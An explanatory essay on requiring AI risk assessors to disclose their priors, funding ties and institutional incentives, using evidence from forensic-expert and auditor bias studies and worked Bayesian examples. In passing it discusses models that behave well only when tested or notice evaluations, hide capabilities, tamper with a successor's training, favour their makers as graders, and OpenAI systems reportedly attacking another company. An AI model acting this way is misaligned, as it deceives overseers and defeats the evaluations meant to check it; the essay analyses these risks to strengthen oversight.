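# Requiring AI risk assessors to disclose their own priors and incentives

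## Who judges AI risk and what they could be asked to disclose

Before deploying an advanced AI system, the company that built it has to judge how much harm it could do. The company tests the system, writes arguments that it is safe enough, and decides whether to release it. Outside organisations, some of them nonprofits, check parts of this work. An assessor is anyone whose judgment of an AI system's risk counts in deciding what to do with it. An outside evaluator is an assessor who does not work for the company being assessed.

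AI risk assessors rarely have a measurement that settles how dangerous AI is. They start with their own beliefs about the answer, and some of them, or their employers, stand to gain or lose by it. Doctors who take money from drug companies and accountants who audit a client's books work under rules about declaring or avoiding such ties, but AI risk assessment has no settled equivalent. Beyond financial ties, there is also the question of whether assessors should record what they believed before they looked at the evidence.

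### Safety cases, capability tests and the decision to deploy

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system's developer usually writes it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about cyberattacks. Its main claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support this. The first is that the system would give no real help to attackers who use conventional methods, even with its safeguards off. The second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Further claims support each of these, and evidence supports the claims at the lowest level.

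Much of the evidence for a case like this comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Company staff and outside evaluators both run them, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents.

Executives make deployment decisions, which are decisions to release a model or put it to use, including inside the company. Barrett and colleagues note that these executives may have a limited technical background. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise from internal use, often long before release, for instance if a misaligned model tampers with the training of its successor. Until recently, outsiders often tested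 only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release.

Assessors first exercise judgment when they choose which threats to test for. A test of hacking skill doesn't show whether a model would deceive its overseers. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside evaluators to follow, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. To the extent that evaluators follow the list, the company under assessment helps choose what they look for.

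The tester then has to decide how hard to push the model. A model that fails a task after one plain prompt may pass with better tools or more attempts, and no tester can try everything. The tester must also judge how far behaviour in a test carries over to ordinary use. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied who the model seemed to be talking to. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab.

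Competent people can also read the same results differently. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable model of its own, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion on the basis of other evidence, but did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

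The last question is how much risk is acceptable. Engineering standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues observe that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much is enough. In a seven-component fragment of the cyber case, they found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming the components were independent and all necessary. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole falls to about 70%. An assessor who is about four percentage points more confident than a colleague in each component can therefore be about 25 points more confident in the whole.

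### What an assessor brings to the work

A prior is the probability an assessor gives a claim before seeing new evidence. Suppose two assessors read the same account of a model failing a test of whether it can help with biological weapons. Before reading it, one thought there was a 50% chance that the model could give such help, and the other thought the chance was 1%. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, they should reach different probabilities even if neither makes a mistake.

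A financial tie is pay, shares, grants, job offers or other money linking an assessor to a party with a stake in the result. Company staff who own shares in their employer have one. A less obvious case is Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of AI models and is now one of OpenAI's outside evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Readers could take the refusal as a sign of independence, or conclude that a firm worth that much to OpenAI has reason to stay on good terms with it.

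An institutional incentive is what an assessor's organisation stands to gain or lose from a finding, such as future access, contracts, funding or standing. METR gave an unusually frank example in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR depends on good working relationships with these companies and acknowledged that this had affected its choices. It let any company drop out silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it withheld an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. It uses free model access from AI companies but takes no funding from them, so readers could not have learned about this dependence or its effects from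 a list of payments.

A conflict of interest is a circumstance that risks letting a secondary interest sway a professional judgment. A person can have one and still judge well, and it doesn't have to involve money. For example, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges credits METR's candour but argues that, under the standards that bind accountants, it would probably have to stand aside from assessing Anthropic.

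Critics have also attacked evaluators' beliefs. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard AI as a grave danger. Such attacks conflate evaluators' ties to friends and funders, which a declaration could cover, with their opinions about AI, which would need a different kind of record.

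### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed placing outside evaluators within the companies, with "employee-like access" and the right to publish what they found. He committed Anthropic to doing so at once. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same kind of access. His promise followed the disclosure that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

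The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for embedded evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have the same access as a senior employee doing comparable work. It also calls for them to be free to say where they disagree with one another and with company staff. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed it within a week.

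On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. It also stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The team has six members, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

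The word "embedded" covers quite different arrangements. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, and warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

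All of these evaluators will see more than they can publish. Anthropic lets them examine safety information and report their reasoned conclusions, but keeps some of the information private because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The first large test of this arrangement came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the public cannot check METR's interpretation against the redacted material.

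A UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish operation, replied on 4 December that the company could not hand over the unredacted report. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a different approach in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra accepts that outside scientists have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but thinks they should not have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions, so evaluators should publish as much of the evidence as possible. That is surely the better remedy when it can be done. Information about the assessor matters most when readers cannot inspect the evidence, because they have little else to go on.

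Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited about 30 AI companies, expects embedded evaluators to make friends among the people they are meant to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". If they are right, a declaration that an evaluator signs at the start of a placement may be out of date before it ends.

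### How a disclosure could work, and on whom

Requiring assessors to disclose their priors and incentives could improve risk judgments in four ways. All four are hypotheses, and some may be true even if others are not.

Readers might use disclosures to adjust how much they rely on an assessment. A board member who learns that an evaluator hopes to be invited back, for example, may give a favourable finding less weight. To adjust well, readers need to know in which direction a tie biases the assessor and roughly by how much. Priors are easier to adjust for than ties such as shareholdings, because a reader who knows an assessor's starting probability can substitute another and recalculate, whereas nobody knows how to convert a shareholding into a change in probability.

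Disclosure might lead assessors to restrain themselves, even if no one ever read what they disclosed. An evaluator who has just written down that their organisation needs the company's goodwill may reconsider dropping an awkward finding, knowing that someone could later compare that decision with the disclosure.

People might also avoid conflicts that they would otherwise have to declare. They could sell shares or turn down a consultancy, and an organisation could assign the assessment to a colleague with no ties. This works only for ties that people can give up without too much hardship. Assessors can't give up a belief about AI risk in the same way, but if they have to declare it, they might be tempted to state a more respectable estimate.

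The fourth possibility, which applies only to beliefs, is that others could score them later. If an assessor records a 10% chance that a model will complete a certain task, and further testing shows whether it does, anyone with the record can compare the forecast with the result. Many such records would show whether the assessor tends to be alarmist or complacent. This works only if the claim is precise and its outcome eventually becomes known. "Catastrophic risk is very low" is hard to score, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in twenty.

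The value of a declaration also depends on who receives it. Public disclosure reaches critics and rival experts, but most of the people it reaches cannot see the underlying evidence, and it exposes personal details such as shareholdings and friendships. A regulator could receive both the private details and the confidential evidence, and could have the power to demand what is missing. Disclosure within the organisation is the easiest to arrange, but the people who learn of a conflict may have the same conflict themselves.

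Under its terms with Transluce, OpenAI screens Transluce's embedded staff for conflicts of interest, so the company being assessed does the checking. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public gets a version that OpenAI may redact and that omits any results on models used only internally. The public also gets an account of the working conditions set out under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations.

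Who receives a disclosure limits which of the four effects it can have. Members of the public can adjust only for what someone shows them. A committee that has both the evidence and the declaration can do more, if its members are willing to act against the company's interest. Scoring requires the least from its audience. It needs only a dated record that the assessor cannot alter afterwards, and a company could keep one for years before publishing any of it.

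## How pay and affiliation change a risk judgment

An interest in the result can affect a risk finding before the assessor has seen any evidence, through the choice of assessor and the choice of what to test. It can also affect how the assessor interprets results, which are often ambiguous, and what the assessor decides to publish, perhaps in agreement with the company. During this work, the assessor may be wondering whether the company will hire them again.

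### Who gets chosen

Frontier AI companies mostly choose their own outside evaluators. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard terms of engagement to stop AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors in this way.

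A company can skew findings by shopping for an evaluator, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would sincerely put the chance that a model can help with a serious cyberattack at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. A company that hires the first gets an estimate of 2%. The payment did not change the estimate, so a list of payments would not reveal the problem. Readers would need to know who else the company considered and why it did not hire them.

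Assessors also choose whom they work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in US jurisdictions with the death penalty whose requests they would accept in capital cases. About two thirds would work for the defence, the prosecution or the court. Another 9% (18 people) would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. On a nine-point scale, average support for the death penalty was 2.0 in the group that refused the prosecution and 3.3 among those who would work for all three. The group is small, but the pattern is what one would expect if beliefs affect which jobs people take.

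Self-selection could make AI evaluators either more or less worried about risk as a group. People who think the companies are reckless may refuse to work with them, leaving the assessments to people who are less worried. But fear of AI is also a reason to become an evaluator.

### Which questions get asked, and which answers get reported

Companies write many of the tests they run on their own models. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that writing a test includes turning a general worry about a risk into specific questions the test can answer. A company can therefore make a reassuring result more likely by its choice of questions, even if it reports every answer accurately.

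A company with a stake in the result can run many tests and publish only the best. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites research that found Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and the noise in their scores is normally distributed, the best score will on average exceed the true level by about 2 standard deviations of that noise. Publishing only that score would be misleading even if all 27 were recorded correctly.

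Medicine has much more evidence than AI on how sponsorship affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a systematic review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Its main results are risk ratios, which show how many times as often something happened in the sponsored studies as in the others.

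| What Lundh and colleagues compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

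If 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies did. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this ratio as moderate in quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low. They describe results on harms as similar in sponsored and other studies, but the interval is so wide that sponsored studies could be a third less likely to report favourable results or almost three times as likely. This makes the review harder to apply to AI safety, where harm is the main question.

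The usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment), so a standard checklist would probably have reassured a reader. The reviewers suggested possible causes including the framing of the question and "spin" in the conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). A company might frame the question in its favour by comparing its drug with a weak rival. Spin could explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less with their results.

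Lundh and colleagues conclude that an industry bias exists. But sponsors were not assigned to studies at random, and companies may pay for trials of products they have good reason to expect will work, which could explain some of the gap. The same doubt applies to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which covers 409 trials with industry money. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and about 80% of those with mixed funding.

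Sponsors can also influence what gets published. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, note that industry sponsors commonly limit academic authors' independence through agreements. For AI, Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. In a rare exception, METR admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims about the companies it studied.

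### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Researchers have to give the same evidence to people on different sides to find out whether affiliation also changes how people read it. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues did this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They already knew that in real trials of sex offenders, prosecution experts tended to give the same people higher risk scores than defence experts did. But lawyers might have picked experts who already favoured their side. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a selection effect, and say that only random assignment could separate it from an allegiance effect, in which experts come to favour a side after it hires them.

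The team offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two instruments for rating offenders. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) depends more on the rater's judgment than the Static-99, which is more standardised. In return, the experts agreed to come back and score case files at $100 each. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 signed up and 108 returned three weeks later. Each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence. The lawyer also hinted at more paid work in future, according to the investigators' project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. The lawyer was part of the experiment and everyone scored the same old cases, but only four people guessed this.

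On the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored offenders about three points higher on the 40-point PCL-R than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two had met in court. In 29% of pairings, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary variation between raters should produce less than 3% of the time. The Static-99 showed a similar but weaker pattern. Neal reports that the two groups' averages were up to 0.85 standard deviations apart. The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders did not explain the differences. But not every expert gave biased scores, as Murrie stressed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

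The experiment is strong evidence that taking a side can change a professional's risk score. It is weaker evidence about money in particular, because the experts got a fee, a conversation with a lawyer and a hint of future work together. It also had no neutral group, so we can't tell which side was further from the right score.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and assigned them to the defence, the victim's side or the court. The three groups' overall ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly, but the defence group emphasised evidence against the allegation more than the victim's group did. Using a structured method to compare rival explanations did not significantly change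 this difference in emphasis. An AI evaluator could likewise report the same overall risk as an unbiased colleague but give a slanted account of the evidence.

### Paying people to be accurate

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested in three experiments whether experts would drop their partisanship if they had a good enough reason.

In the first experiment, 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm judged five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. This gap appeared even though nobody had a real client and the participants had reason to be careful, since all had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut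 down after a conviction for obstructing justice. But an investor may prefer caution, so some of the gap could come from the investor's auditors being too strict rather than the company's being too lenient.

The second experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of eight professors. Although the bonus rewarded accuracy whichever side an agent represented, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

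Pay for accuracy did not remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but there was no group without the bonus for comparison. The bonus was also very small, and a professional with a career at stake might try harder.

Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents for their advice. Some got a flat fee, some got more if their client struck a better deal, and some hoped for future business from the client. These terms made no significant difference to the private valuations, and agents on a flat fee still leaned towards their clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's rule against payments that depend on findings, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also recommends, is sensible, but a flat fee may not be enough to make an evaluator neutral. But the experiment had only 56 agents in six groups, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay.

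In the third experiment, all the agents got a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Valuations by agents who never met their clients favored those clients by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it would support a safeguard mentioned in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, in which colleagues who are not embedded in the company periodically review the evaluators' findings.

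### Deliberate shading and unnoticed bias

A declaration might deter assessors from knowingly leaving out an awkward result, but it gives assessors who sincerely find that result unconvincing no particular reason to change their conclusion, because they have nothing to hide.

The private valuations are the best evidence here that people can be biased without meaning to be. Agents who knew the right answer and were only flattering their clients could have collected the bonus by writing it down. The agents recognized some bias in their own valuations, rating it 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, but they badly underestimated its size. Buyers' agents in the second experiment thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of agents bet they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure,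 and only 25% were.

Forensic experts had a similar blind spot. In follow-up surveys, all the participants agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought themselves relatively free of it. Those in the public sector suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. The surveys can't rule out that some experts deliberately adjusted scores to win more work, since they would be unlikely to admit it. But the responses fit what *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls "moral seduction", in which professionals don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

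Declarations may therefore counter some effects of pay and affiliation better than others. People know when they are choosing an evaluator, setting the scope of a test or cutting a paragraph from a report, so they could be asked to record and explain those decisions. Reading an ambiguous result too generously is much harder to declare, because the assessor may not notice doing it.

Fear of losing future work could affect assessors in either way. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on continued demand from AI companies may produce favourable assessments to stay on good terms. The direct evidence for this is thin. In the second experiment, agents who hoped for future business endorsed their client's valuation unconditionally only 17% of the time, while other agents did so about half the time. Two thirds of the hopeful agents' revisions pushed the price further in the client's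 favour, so they seem to have been trying to impress the client by being useful rather than acting independently. Neither that experiment nor Murrie's tested what happens when an assessor might lose access rather than money, which is the more pressing worry for an evaluator like METR that takes no funding from AI companies.

### How far this applies to AI evaluators

Automation should leave less room for bias in scoring, and the weaker effect on the more standardised Static-99 is consistent with this. But people still choose the test conditions, which can change the results a great deal. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a fixed procedure scored about 81% of the answers from multiple-choice responses, and AI models judged the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 did 24.7 percentage points worse on one test of truthfulness when it ran inside a scaffold, or surrounding program, that broke up the content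 of the questions. Two other scaffolds lowered its scores by only 1.3 and 2.0 points. An assessor who wanted a good result could have chosen a favourable scaffold without changing the scoring.

People also interpret the scores. Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 experts who assess sex offenders and found signs that how they reported and interpreted scores on a version of the Static-99 varied with which side usually hired them, as described in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. The survey can't show whether the experts adapted to that side or were hired because they already leaned its way. Still, an AI evaluator makes much the same kind of decision when judging whether a 40% success rate on a hacking test is alarming.

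AI models used as graders may have their own biases. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some models play down controversies about the companies that made them, but found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. That does not establish that they would grade their makers' products generously. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested this more directly by replacing any judge on a three-model panel that came from the same company as the model under test. The share of behaviour rated safe fell by between 0.4 and 2.0 percentage points across four models, and every confidence interval included zero. Any favouritism in the panel's ratings was therefore small, although the other two judges may have masked some of it. In medicine, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found that same-provider judges and human raters did change how safe AI systems appeared.

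The experiments are harder to apply to AI evaluators' payment terms. Some evaluators charge fees, while others get only access and computing resources. The experiments suggest that working for someone can be enough to create a bias, so the absence of a fee is not very reassuring. But the participants had at most a few hundred dollars at stake and no lasting relationship with the client. An AI evaluator might have far more to gain from pleasing a company, and far more to lose if a favourable finding turned out to be wrong.

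The true level of risk from an AI system often stays unknown, so nobody can measure an evaluator's error as Moore and colleagues did with the professors' valuation. Random assignment avoids this problem, because Murrie's team could show that the two sides' scores differed without knowing the correct score. But no published study appears to have used random assignment with AI evaluators, or to have measured in any other way how much pay or affiliation changes their findings.

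## How prior beliefs change what the same evidence shows

Removing every financial tie and institutional incentive would not make assessors agree, because they would still start from different priors. Bayes' rule shows how much difference that makes. It is easiest to use with odds, which divide the probability that a claim is true by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25. The rule is then:

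posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the probability an assessor gives the claim after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the assessor's probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

### One clean test, two verdicts

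Suppose a test for a dangerous capability flags 80% of models that have it and 10% of models that don't. The test does not flag the model under assessment. That result has a 20% chance if the model has the capability and a 90% chance if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 0.22.

An unworried assessor starts with a 2% prior, or odds of about 0.02. Multiplying those odds by 0.22 gives about 0.0045, a posterior of about 0.5%. A worried assessor starts at 40%, or odds of 0.67, and ends at odds of 0.15, or about 13%. If the company's rule is to hold back any model with more than a 10% chance of having the capability, only the unworried assessor clears the model.

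| Prior | After one clean result | After two independent clean results | After one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 14% |
| 40% | 13% | 3% | 84% |

A second clean result would lower the worried assessor's estimate to about 3%, and both assessors would clear the model. They would also have agreed if the test had flagged the model, since a flag puts both their estimates over the limit.

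Working the rule backwards gives the priors at which the test result cannot change the decision. With this test and this limit, anyone who starts above 33% will refuse to clear the model even after one clean result, and anyone who starts below about 1.4% will clear it even after a flag. For assessors between those two priors, the decision depends on the result. A reader who knows an assessor's prior and the test's error rates can therefore work out whether the test could have changed that assessor's mind, which they could not do from the result alone.

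The second clean result counts for this much only if it is independent of the first. A model that hides a capability because it recognises one test will probably recognise a similar one, so a clean result on the second test adds little evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

Assessors can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. A third assessor might start at 40%, like the worried one, but think the test would catch the capability only 40% of the time because models may hide it. For this assessor, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.67, and the posterior is 31% rather than the worried assessor's 13%. Someone comparing only their priors would find no difference. A useful record of an assessor's beliefs would therefore have to include how reliable they expected the test to be.

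### When more testing brings assessors together

With enough direct evidence, most priors stop mattering. For example, an assessor's prior about how often a model fails some safety test is a curve over all possible failure rates, from 0 to 100%. A common choice is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which has an average of a/(a + b). Here a and b act like counts of failures and successes the assessor has already seen. Each new failure adds 1 to a, and each new success adds 1 to b.

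One assessor starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which makes every failure rate equally likely and has an average of 50%. The other starts with Beta(1, 99), which has an average of 1%. After 300 runs without a failure, these become Beta(1, 301) and Beta(1, 399), with averages of about 0.33% and 0.25%. The averages were 50-fold apart and now differ by about a third. If the limit is 1%, both are below it, so there is no need to know either assessor's prior.

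This works because both assessors held their priors loosely. A third assessor with a prior of Beta(1, 9999) starts at an average of 0.01% and barely moves after 300 clean runs. This assessor would need about 30,000 clean runs to get as close to the Beta(1, 1) assessor as the other two got to each other in 300. A single percentage doesn't show how firmly someone holds a belief, which can matter as much as the belief itself.

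### Tests that bear only indirectly on a catastrophe

Three hundred clean runs are evidence about how a model behaves in similar runs. An assessor judging the risk of catastrophe must also decide whether the model will behave the same way in real use, and whether the failures being tested for are the kind that lead to severe harm. More runs of the same test do not help much with either question.

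Suppose one assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that a model is safe, a 10% chance that it is openly dangerous, and a 30% chance that it is dangerous but behaves well whenever anyone tests it. Another assessor's figures are 89%, 10% and 1%. After a long series of clean test runs has nearly ruled out open danger, the first assessor should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 33%, and the second at about 1%. Another million clean runs would change neither figure, because a safe model and a well-disguised one would both pass (a likelihood ratio of 1). Only a different kind of evidence could tell the two apart, such as a reliable reading of the model's internal workings.

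Real evaluations have gaps of this sort. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reviews the August report's evidence on whether AI could replace the company's researchers. One measure, CoBench, is the share of problems from Anthropic's past work for which a model can find the root cause, excluding problems that one of Anthropic's earlier models already solved reliably. An internal model known as Model 2 scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a score of 85% would represent a model able to replace its research staff entirely. Running the test more often would measure Model 2's score more precisely, but it would not show whether 85% is the right threshold. That depends on someone's prior beliefs about how much diagnosing old problems resembles doing new research.

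Anthropic wrote in the same report that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood that automated research would then lead to catastrophe. It called very large impacts "at least plausible" if AI came to do nearly everything people do in key fields of research. No current test could put a number on that likelihood, so two assessors who agree on every benchmark score can still disagree widely about the risk.

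### Stating a few beliefs and assuming the worst about the rest

Picking a whole curve such as Beta(1, 1) makes assessors claim more than they believe. An assessor may be 50% sure that a system fails at most once in 1,000 runs but have no opinion on the rest of the curve. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs like that one, and the method finds the least reassuring conclusion that any prior consistent with them would give.

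Suppose a system must have a failure rate of no more than 1%, and it has passed 300 runs in a row. The assessor has disclosed only a prior belief that there is a 50% chance the rate is 0.1% or less. The worst prior consistent with this puts half the probability at exactly 0.1% and half just above 1%. A system with a 0.1% failure rate would pass all 300 runs about 74% of the time, and one just over the limit would do so about 5% of the time. The assessor can therefore be at least 94% confident that the system meets the requirement. If the assessor had initially given the low failure rate only a 10% chance, that minimum would be 63%.

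The Beta(1, 1) prior gives about 95% after the same 300 runs, though before them it gives only a one in 1,000 chance that the failure rate is 0.1% or less. The probability rises so much because the prior spreads most of its doubt over failure rates like 20% or 60%, which a few dozen clean runs would rule out. The worst-case prior puts all the doubt just above the limit, where clean runs are least informative. A prior that looks neutral can therefore account for much of the reassurance in a result.

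This caution requires more testing. To be 95% confident, the assessor who started at 50% needs about 325 clean runs, and the one who started at 10% needs about 570. Critics could fairly object that hardly anyone holds a prior with all its doubt concentrated at a single point. The method also doesn't help with indirect tests. If an assessor has said there is a 30% chance that the model behaves well only when tested, no number of passes will bring that chance below 30%.

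This format is useful for disclosure because an assessor can state and defend one or two beliefs in a sentence, and readers can see how much of the final confidence came from them. Other formats for stating a prior require more from the assessor.

### Confidence in a safety case

Barrett and colleagues treat confidence in a safety case as a degree of belief in its main claim, most naturally expressed as a probability. This probability is a posterior, so it depends on someone's priors even if nobody wrote them down. They compare it to confidence in a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20. If that record is a good guide to the future, people can be 95% confident in the next such forecast. The 95% describes the forecasting process rather than tomorrow's weather. People who write safety cases about catastrophes have no comparable record, so they have to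 estimate the probability using judgment.

Developers can also choose how much to claim. A developer could argue with rather low confidence that a system poses no cyber risk at all, or with more confidence that the chance of damage above a given amount is no more than a given percentage. Readers who see only the confidence figure may not notice that a high figure applies to a modest claim.

Barrett and colleagues worry that outsiders can't have much confidence in probabilities they can't reproduce, whether because the estimates are subjective or because the reasoning is hidden. They suggest a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing each other's reasoning. In their version, AI models take the place of the experts, so anyone can rerun the procedure. This would make the estimates easier to check, but it would not remove the priors, because the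 models' estimates depend on what they learned in training. A panel of models could consistently repeat the same mistake. They also suggest bringing in outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, which seems a better defence against a belief that everyone inside the company shares.

One way to combine confidence in the components of an argument is to add up the doubts about each. The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed this total, even if the components depend on one another, as they often do. In its August report, Anthropic based its case about misaligned models on eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if that one were false. A reader who doubts the first claim from the start should therefore doubt much of the rest, however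 well Anthropic argues for each part.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its earlier assessment. Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium". Some of this difference may come from how they use the words, since, as Mowshowitz points out, nobody has strictly defined the three labels.

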